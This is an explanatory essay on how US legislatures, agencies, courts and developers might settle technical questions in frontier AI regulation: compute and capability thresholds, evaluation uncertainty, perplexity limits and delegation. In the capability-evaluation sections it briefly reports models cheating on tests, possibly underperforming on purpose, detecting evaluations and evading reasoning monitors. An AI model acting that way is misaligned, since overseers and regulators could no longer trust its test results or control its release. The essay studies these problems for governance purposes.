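# Which institutions should settle technical questions in frontier AI regulation

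## What is a technical question in frontier AI regulation, and who could answer it?

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and official policies that apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These rules depend on technical judgements. For example, a statute may cover only models trained with more than a stated amount of computation, or only models with a stated dangerous capability, and someone must decide whether a particular model qualifies. Legislatures, expert agencies, courts, or private experts under public supervision could make that decision, and if none of them does, the developer makes it.

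By the autumn of 2026, the US Congress had not chosen among three rival bills described in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Fidler and Kristoffersen, 2026). One would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt a frontier model, another would put a "kill switch" in private hands, and a third would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors.

### One release, five questions

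Suppose a developer wants to release a newly trained model next month, but the law forbids releasing any model with dangerous cyberattack skills unless the developer has adequate safeguards. The developer's tests put the model slightly below the legal threshold for dangerous skill, and a government tester puts it slightly above.

Events in 2026 came close to this. In April the AI company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find highly complex software flaws and work out how to exploit them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, thought it might be the first frontier model in years that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), a written instruction to government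 agencies that calls for a classified test of cyber capability to identify "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. The order does not define the term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and developers may decline its request to give the government a 30-day look at new models.

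The imaginary dispute contains five questions:

1. Does the law cover this model at all?
2. Where does the line for cyberattack skill lie?
3. Has this model crossed it?
4. Do the safeguards suffice?
5. How much remaining risk is acceptable?

The five questions mix fact, prediction, legal meaning and value in very different proportions, though all of them look technical and an engineer could say something useful about each.

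Whether a law covers a particular model comes closest to a plain question of fact, if the legislature writes the law that way. The usual test is a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, both used 10^26 operations as a stopgap. Regulators can measure and verify such a number. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold tracks risk less well over time. An early version of SB 1047 tried to fix this by also covering any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10^26 model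 of 2024. That would have kept the law from going out of date as quickly, but applying it would have required predicting a model's performance as well as counting operations, and people could have disputed what "reasonably" meant.

Where to draw the line is partly a value judgement, even when the measurements behind it are good. Howard Shelanski, who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, gave an example at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Law, Policy, and Federal Agency Decision-Making* (2025). He said the statistical link between coal dust concentrations and the lung disease silicosis is a matter of science, but which concentration counts as "dangerous" is a matter of policy. Similarly, if tests of cyberattack skill show that a model can break into 40 of 100 practice systems, someone must still judge whether 40 is dangerous and 30 tolerable.

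Whether a model has crossed a legal threshold is a question of both fact and law. David Barron, a federal appeals judge, illustrated this at the same workshop with a 1944 case about newsboys. The meaning of "employee" in a statute is a question of law, the newsboys' hours and wages are questions of fact, and whether a newsboy is an employee is a question of both. Similarly, Executive Order 14110 referred to models that enable "powerful" cyber operations against "a wide range" of targets, and a test score cannot determine what those words mean. The facts are also hard to establish, because capability evaluations, the tests meant to show what a model can do, are unreliable.

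Assessing a model's safeguards requires predicting what future attackers will do, which is a separate question from how capable the model is. A highly capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a less capable one with none. Executive Order 14110 kept the two questions separate, so a model could meet its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" even if the developer released it with technical safeguards.

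Acceptable risk is a question of value. George Gray, a former science adviser at the Environmental Protection Agency, told the workshop that American regulators have no agreed definition of it and tolerate different levels in different settings. Some drafters set it as a number. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a draft that the company sent to Congress in 2026. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter piece summarising Politico's account, adds that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent. No experiment could show that 50 deaths is a better threshold than 20. Once the number is law, somebody still has to predict whether a given model is likely to exceed it.

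### Questions put to science that science cannot answer

Some questions in such disputes are what the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called "trans-scientific" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). They look like questions of fact and can be phrased in scientific language, but science cannot answer them.

His best example is the effect of low-dose radiation on mice. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setters of the time accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. A laboratory would need about eight billion mice to confirm that at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 per cent. The question has an answer, but the experiment needed to find it is too large to run.

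Rare disasters raise a similar difficulty. Engineers estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident by listing the ways components could fail and combining the known failure rates. Weinberg cites a result of about one in ten million per reactor per year. Checking it directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to see, on average, one accident. No one can prove that the list of failures is complete, either.

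Weinberg gave three reasons why science may be unable to answer a question. The research may be impractically expensive, the subject may vary too much (his example was the behaviour of a particular individual), or the question may concern what is valuable rather than what is true. All three apply to the cyberattack case, because judging safeguards requires estimating rare failures and guessing what particular attackers will try, and deciding how much risk is acceptable is a value judgment.

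He also showed how to separate the part of a question that science can answer. Experts agree that if every safety rod in a certain type of reactor failed at the moment the turbine tripped, a catastrophe would follow unless engineers had added further protection. That is a scientific finding, but whether all the rods could ever fail together is a trans-scientific question on which experts with sound credentials disagree. A regulator could divide the safeguards question the same way. Testers can find out whether the model, with its protections switched off, will write a working attack on a given system, but not whether some attacker will get past the protections in the next two years.

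Weinberg thought different institutions suit different kinds of question. Scientific questions should go through the procedures of science, such as experiment and peer criticism. Trans-scientific questions should go through adversary procedures, where opposing experts face questioning before someone with power to decide. Politics should settle choices of value. He applied this scheme to the supersonic airliner, which was controversial at the time. Scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer, a hearing might help with the disputed effect of engine exhaust on the ozone layer, and politicians should decide whether to build the aircraft at all.

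The case for the hearing is that experts dislike admitting where their knowledge stops, and cross-examination can force them to. Weinberg thought that neither side in a bitter dispute over low-level radiation was willing to say that the question was unresolvable. But he conceded that lawyers are poor judges of scientific competence, and he took seriously the complaint that members of the public come to such hearings less well informed than the company seeking a licence.

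A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, raised the good objection that Weinberg had lumped together questions science can never answer and questions it cannot answer yet. Better tests may one day settle whether an AI model has a given skill at cyberattack, but no test will ever settle how many deaths are acceptable. Having a panel of experts argue over a model's skill might therefore suit present ignorance but be wasteful in five years. Technology can also move a question across the boundary between what science can and cannot answer. Weinberg's own example was the dispute over reactor emissions, which eased once engineers could build reactors that emitted a hundredth of the permitted dose or less. Much stronger safeguards from an AI developer could ease some disputes in the same way.

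People can also hide policy choices in technical language. Fidler and Kristoffersen warn that in the debate over frontier models, the word "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. An official who announces that a model "failed the cyber test" is reporting both a measurement and a decision about how much danger the public should bear.

### From statute to courtroom

In American law, a line of this kind usually passes through four stages. A legislature passes a statute, which may draw the line itself or give an agency the power to draw it, which lawyers call delegation. The agency then writes a rule, a general regulation with the force of law. For a federal rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to them, publish the final text and wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from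 proposal to final rule at several months to several years, though an agency can skip steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

Next, an official decides a single case. The official looks at the test results for one model and tells the developer that the model exceeds the threshold. If the developer objects, it can sue, and a court then examines whether the agency acted lawfully, which is called judicial review.

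The court normally works from the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made its decision, and does not rerun the tests. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that judges often cannot tell whether an agency reached the correct technical conclusion, but they can check whether it gave its real reasons and considered all the evidence. If a developer wins, the court will often send the matter back to the agency for a new decision rather than find for itself that the model is safe. Judges have more freedom to decide what the statute means, especially since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

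A legislature can divide the five questions among these stages in many ways. It could settle coverage itself by writing a threshold of 10^26 operations into the statute, ask an agency to set the threshold for cyberattack capability by rule, and leave the agency to judge each model and its safeguards case by case. A statute that tells an agency to prevent "unreasonable" risk also lets the agency decide how much risk is acceptable, even if that isn't obvious from the wording.

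Executive Order 14409 bypasses most of this. It rests on existing powers, and participation is voluntary. The White House finished its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers as unknown to outsiders.

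### Four tests for imperfect institutions

Four tests help to compare the bodies that might decide: knowledge, speed, accountability and openness to correction.

Knowledge means what an institution can find out and understand. Agencies usually know more about their field than the legislatures that create them or the courts that review them, and Caputo treats this gap as the basic problem of administrative law. A former congressional staffer at the National Academies workshop said that staff in Congress are not equipped to write prescriptive laws. But *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's frontier AI law, acknowledges that frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise. In the running example, the developer knows the most but also has a product to sell.

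Speed is how quickly an institution can make a decision and revise it as the technology changes. In the 1990s, American export controls defined supercomputers by operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so officials had to revise the figure repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became useless. But a quick decision can also be a bad one. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench ineffective policy, while late rules may leave the public exposed.

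Accountability concerns whom the decision-maker answers to. Legislators answer to voters, and agency heads answer to the president and, less directly, to Congress. Federal judges, by design, answer to almost no one. A company answers to its owners and customers. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised Anthropic's restraint over Mythos but insisted that voluntary restraint is not a system of governance, because the next developer may choose differently.

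Openness to correction means that anyone can find a mistake and get it corrected. It differs from accountability, as the classified test shows. The NSA director answers to an elected president, but a researcher outside government who suspects that the test measures the wrong thing has no way to show it. Weinberg thought that public argument had improved American reactors, which had containment shells when Soviet ones did not, though he allowed that an influential American safety committee might explain the difference.

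No institution does well on all four, and doing better on one often means doing worse on another. The comment period that slows a rule down also lets outsiders catch its errors. One institution's weakness therefore proves little until it is compared with the alternatives. This is the central idea of the legal scholar Neil Komesar, whose book *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) compares the market, the political process and the courts and finds all of them flawed. Shaffer (2013), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, argues that anyone who wants courts to defer less to agencies has to weigh the defects of courts as well. An agency's shortage of engineers is a reason to prefer judges only if judges would understand the evidence better. Doing nothing is also a choice of institution, since it leaves the decision to the market, which here means the developer.

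Komesar's method compares institutions mainly by who takes part in them. Markets favour the better informed, politics favours organised groups, and litigation favours those who can pay for it. In the cyberattack case, the developer will take part in every institution and bring lawyers, but a hospital whose records an attacker might steal next year doesn't know it has a stake. Majorities can also do harm. Shaffer's example is security policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when most Americans had reason to want protection and minorities bore the worst of the measures. A public frightened by AI hacking might likewise accept restrictions that fall mainly on a few.

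Critics say the method focuses too narrowly on incentives, or that it is unwieldy because so many things vary at once. Shaffer defends it but concedes that the comparison is empty without evidence of how real institutions behave. For the model awaiting release, that means finding out how many people at the agency can run the test and how long a court would take to hear the appeal.

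## Why are AI capabilities hard to judge against a legal threshold?

A capability threshold depends on how well a finished model performs at something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, while a compute threshold depends only on how much computation was used to train it.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | Success at tasks that resemble a dangerous activity |
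| When it can be known | Roughly, before training starts | After training, and again after each upgrade |
| Who holds the data | The developer, and partly the owner of the data centre | The developer, and any outside tester it lets in |
| How a developer could game it | Leave some stages of training out of the count | Test with weak tools, or train the model to do badly on the test |
| How it ages | Better training methods let dangerous models slip under it | Models improve until the test can no longer tell them apart |

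### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training computation in advance. The usual rule of thumb for a standard language model is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations. A regulator can use this estimate to demand safety tests before the model exists, which it cannot do with a capability threshold.

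But the rule of thumb covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for completing tasks such as solving problems and writing code. This also takes computation, and a law has to specify whether it counts toward the threshold.

Outsiders can rarely calculate how much computing went into training a model, because the leading companies keep their figures secret. But in December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that relying on that figure had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform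 for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation.

The disclosure shows how compute can be a poor proxy for capability. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given skill to a third each year. A skill that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 10^25 in 2026, and a law with a threshold still at 10^26 would not cover a model trained with that smaller amount. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25, the figure the European Union already uses.

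The old threshold may still cover the very largest models. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's biggest models may have exceeded 10^26.

Risk depends on access as well as capability. A model that anyone can download is more dangerous than an equally capable one that only a few hundred vetted security teams can use. A capability threshold avoids the need to infer capability from compute, but someone then has to measure capability.

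### How a test becomes a finding

A capability evaluation has four steps, and each can produce misleading results. Testers choose tasks, connect the model to software that lets it attempt them, score the attempts, and infer from the scores what the model could do elsewhere.

A model can cross a legal threshold because the tasks used to test it have changed, even if the model has not. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports results as a "time horizon", a measure it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, as *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. If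 a law had set a threshold of three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it because METR changed the test. The new figure was well within the old margin of error, but that margin ran from 68 to 281 minutes, which is too wide for applying a legal threshold.

Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found models weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from test scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in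 has worked.

A model's test score can depend as much on the test setup as on the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, with the standard setup, and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports these results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. If a law set its threshold at 80 per cent, the model would fall below it with the standard setup and above it with the adapted one. Both scores are valid, but the standard setup makes it easier to compare models fairly, while the adapted one gives better evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of a model.

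Even routine changes to testing software can affect a model's score. When METR moved from its own testing program to one built by the UK AI Security Institute, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the same tasks. Results also depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds at a break-in one time in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. A statute that refers to what a model "can do" does not specify how many tries the model gets.

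Scoring introduces errors of its own. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, an AI system that reviewed the model's written reasoning caught many cases of cheating, according to the *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A tester who checks only final answers may count such attempts as successes. Time horizons also depend on how long people take to do the same tasks, and as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

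Test results are hardest to interpret when the model fails. A model that breaks into a practice network without cheating has the skill, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools, or it may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with the model, reported more signs than before that the model could detect when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026).

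METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to have deliberately underperformed, partly because nothing in the model's reasoning suggested it. That method has since become less reassuring, because the same system card found that GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### Twenty-seven tasks out of fifty

Even a flawless test leaves some uncertainty, because it uses only a sample of the tasks a model might attempt. Suppose the law covers any model that can solve at least half of a defined class of hacking tasks. A tester draws 50 tasks at random from that class, and the model solves 27, or 54 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a standard statistical range for the model's true success rate, runs from about 40 to 67 per cent. That range includes rates above and below 50 per cent, so the test cannot settle whether the law covers the model. A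 model whose true success rate was exactly half would solve 27 or more tasks in about one in three such tests.

Adding tasks would reduce the uncertainty, but slowly. The tester would need about 600 tasks to show with the same confidence that a model with a 54 per cent success rate was above the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but real test sets are closer to a collection of whatever good tasks the testers managed to write.

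Whether the developer may release the model then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the model is above the threshold, 27 out of 50 is not enough to stop the release, but if the developer must show that the model is below it, the same result blocks the release. Statistics cannot settle which rule is right, because that depends on whether it is worse to hold back a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

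Something similar happened in November 2026 with a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when capabilities are advancing, or look set to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the company had already met it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which had just studied the question inside Anthropic, but she had no part in that study.

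*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's central estimate that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the legal threshold were two, that range would support arguments both that it had been crossed and that it hadn't. For now, the threshold is part of Anthropic's own policy, and the company decides whether it has crossed it.

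### A rule that takes eighteen months

Capabilities also change while officials are writing the rule. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If an agency took 18 months to turn a proposal into a binding rule, horizons would double five times at that rate, a 32-fold increase. The longest horizon the paper reports for a public model is 27 hours, and 32 times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time human work.

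The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At METR's older estimate of seven months, which covered 2019 to 2025, horizons would grow about sixfold in 18 months. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates behind it. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

A model that can complete tasks 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

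Specialists also have trouble keeping up. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours. The median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. A month after the forecast, a new model had reached about 12 hours.

How much AI progress undermines a rule depends on how the rule is written. A rule that covers any model as capable as the best of 2026 will soon cover nearly every new model. If the rule instead names a fixed danger, such as the ability to shut down a hospital network, the threshold can stay the same, but regulators will need to replace the test regularly. METR said in January that its expanded task set had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do.

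### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that might avoid some of these problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the one that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and lower values are better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

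Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea of limits on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each increase in capability would require safeguards first.

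Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number and has remained informative while many other tests have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Unlike a count of operations, it also reflects improvements in pretraining methods.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but gave three reasons why loss would make a poor limit. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reports his reasons and figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

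Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall capability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. His second objection was that developers could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. His third was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. He also proposed tracking the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

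Research from outside Anthropic supports the first objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (the error range is 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

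A highly capable model could also satisfy a perplexity limit, at least in principle. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, its perplexity is infinite, and it would comply with any limit on how low perplexity may go. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions would be harder to catch. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, since a company might have good reasons to change its training objective or the way it divides text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal as a first standard that the industry could improve over time.

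Comparing companies is harder still. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. But someone would have to run that body, and Pachocki's proposal does not say who would decide whether a company had kept to the limit.

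### What a competent judge needs

Whoever judges such evidence needs access to the model and the records behind it. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers could not check METR's conclusions against the missing evidence. An agency that relied on such evidence would have to show it to a reviewing court or ask the judges to take its conclusions on trust.

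Whoever judges a model's capabilities also needs skilled staff. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the developer's training algorithms and inspect its data to catch a manipulated perplexity score. Other staff would have to write new tests as models become too capable for the old ones, and AI cannot yet take over that job. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design evaluations, its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful.

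Testing also takes a lot of computing power. Ten attempts at each of 600 hacking tasks make 6,000 runs, and some may last for hours. If auditors suspect that a developer has hidden a model's skill, they may have to train the model further to bring it out. An agency without enough computing power of its own would have to ask the developer for it.

Independence from the developer is the hardest of the four to combine with the others, because the developer controls the model and much of the expertise. METR's confidence in its GPT-5 results was based partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist. It was sensible to ask OpenAI, since nobody else knew the answers, but a regulator would want some way to verify them.

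The debate over compute thresholds has the same weakness. McCandlish said a threshold of 10^25 would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, but he acknowledged that he had not seen the competitors' figures. Only a body with the power to collect those figures from every developer could find out whether he was right.

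## What should the legislature decide itself?

In the United States, only Congress can give a federal body the power to demand those figures. Congress also has to decide how much else to settle in the statute. It could write the threshold for dangerous cyberattack skill into the law, or name the harm it wants to prevent and leave an agency or the courts to work out the threshold.

The main argument for settling a matter in the statute is that voters can remove the people who decided it. This matters most when deciding how much risk is acceptable, which test results can't determine. But legislators often have reasons to avoid that choice. *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (Stephenson 2006) lists the explanations scholars have given for vague statutes. Some are legitimate, such as experts' greater knowledge and the impossibility of foreseeing every case, but legislators may also want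 to avoid blame for an unpopular decision. For example, they can vote to prevent "unreasonable" risk without saying whether 50 deaths would be too many.

Statutes are also stable, because changing one takes both chambers and usually the president's signature. A developer planning a months-long training run can rely more on a statutory threshold than on one an official can revise. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that statutes are harder to challenge in court, too. A developer can argue that an agency skipped the comment period, ignored evidence or exceeded its powers, but those arguments don't apply to a threshold set by Congress.

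The drawback is that Congress has to pass another law to fix a mistake. The final version of California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the bill's exemption for models that cost less than $100 million to train. As computing power got cheaper, models well above the compute threshold might eventually have been exempt.

Congress can write definitions that change without a new statute. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives several examples. The federal pesticide law lets the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declare any organism a "pest." The food and drug law defines "drug" partly by reference to a private handbook, the United States Pharmacopoeia, including its future editions. An agency cannot adopt future editions in a regulation, because it must specify which version of an outside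 standard it is using. So if Congress wanted the legal test for cyberattack skill to change whenever a standards body improved it, Congress would have to put that in the statute.

Congress can also speed up rulemaking. The Food and Drug Administration estimates that its rules take three and a half years on average, according to Van Arsdale and Frazier. A statute can require an agency to update its rules regularly, or let it issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. For decades, one agency issued weekly limits on sales of farm produce without the usual notice, because nobody could predict the weather and the market a month ahead.

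### The office Congress closed

Congress once had its own technical office, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and put under a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The office grew to about 140 full-time staff and wrote some 750 reports. In 1983, it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found that the evidence did not support using them to screen employees. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Legislators could settle that question by statute because lie detectors were not improving every few months.

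In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. Critics had also complained that the office's reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late to be useful. Congress never repealed the founding statute, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget left it out.

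Two older bodies now do parts of the job. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began writing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. The Congressional Research Service explains bills and answers members' questions. In a 2019 review ordered by Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening these two bodies rather than reviving the old office. Both exist to advise legislators rather than test frontier models.

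More technical staff would help Congress decide which matters it can safely settle for years and which it should leave open, but they would not help it pass new laws much faster.

### When does it pay to delegate?

Legislators who pass a vague statute cannot be sure what an agency or court will do with it, so political scientists sometimes call such a statute a policy lottery. In their book *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran asked when a rational legislature would prefer that lottery to writing the details itself. A much simpler model in the same tradition shows what the answer depends on.

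Suppose experts score models on their skill at cyberattacks, and Congress's best guess today is that a model becomes too dangerous to release at 10 points. By the time regulators apply the law, the right threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within R points of that guess. The loss is the square of the distance between the threshold in force and the right one, so an error of two points is four times as bad as an error of one.

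If Congress writes 10 into the statute, the average loss is R²/3, which is the average of x² when x is equally likely to take any value from −R to R. With R = 3, the loss is 3.

A delegate chooses after the evidence is available, but has two weaknesses. The first is bias, b, a consistent difference between the threshold it sets and the one Congress would have wanted. An agency that depends on developers for information might, for example, set thresholds too high. The second is random error in reading the evidence, with variance s². The delegate's average loss is b² + s².

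| Who sets the threshold | Calculation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, fixed at 10 | 3² / 3 | 3.00 |
| Agency with a bias of 1 | 1² + 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Court with a bias of 0.5 | 0.5² + 2 | 2.25 |
| Agency with a bias of 1.7 | 1.7² + 0.5 | 3.39 |

When the agency's bias is 1, the agency does best, the court comes second and the statute does worst. The court is less biased than the agency but makes larger errors, because judges understand the evidence less well. If the agency's bias rises while its expertise stays the same, it falls behind the court at a bias of about 1.3 and behind the statute at about 1.6, so at 1.7 it does worst of the three.

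These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured an AI regulator's bias on this scale. But the best institution in the model depends on R, so the five questions need not all go to the same one. If R were 2 instead of 3, the fixed rule would lose only 1.33 and do better than every delegate in the table. If R were 5, the rule would lose 8.33, and even the more biased agency would do far better. Tests of cyberattack skill are changing quickly, so R is large for anything that depends on them. R is much smaller for acceptable risk, because next year's test results are unlikely to change anyone's mind about how many deaths are tolerable. That favours writing acceptable risk into the statute and leaving the tests to someone else.

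Congress can also delegate within limits. Suppose the agency has a bias of 1.7 towards high thresholds, and Congress lets it choose any threshold up to 11.3. If we ignore random error, the ceiling cuts the average loss from 2.89 to 1.80. The agency can still respond to new evidence, but the ceiling stops it from adding its full bias when the right threshold is high. This works only if Congress knows which way the agency leans.

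The model leaves out a lot. It treats an overly lax threshold as no worse than an overly strict one, although the first might allow a disaster and the second might only delay a product. It assumes that delegates decide at once and at no cost. It has Congress choose between an agency and a court, but in practice courts review what agencies do. It also measures bias as departure from what Congress wanted, which may not be what the public needs.

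### Agencies shift over time, courts differ between issues

The model gives each delegate a constant bias, but real delegates vary. Stephenson examines how they vary, using a formal model of a legislator who dislikes risk. He argues that an agency tends to be consistent across issues but change its position over time, while courts tend to vary from issue to issue but stick to their past decisions.

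In the cyberattack case, a single agency head might be strict about the threshold, the test and the safeguards, and a new head might relax all three after an election. If courts decided instead, one panel of judges might be strict about thresholds and another lenient about safeguards, and both rulings could stand for decades.

Delegating to an agency and delegating to the courts insure a legislator against different risks. A legislator who delegates to an agency may lose on every issue for four years but can hope to win them back later. Delegating to the courts makes losing on every issue unlikely, but any losses will probably last. The legislator also has to weigh this insurance against the drawbacks of inconsistency.

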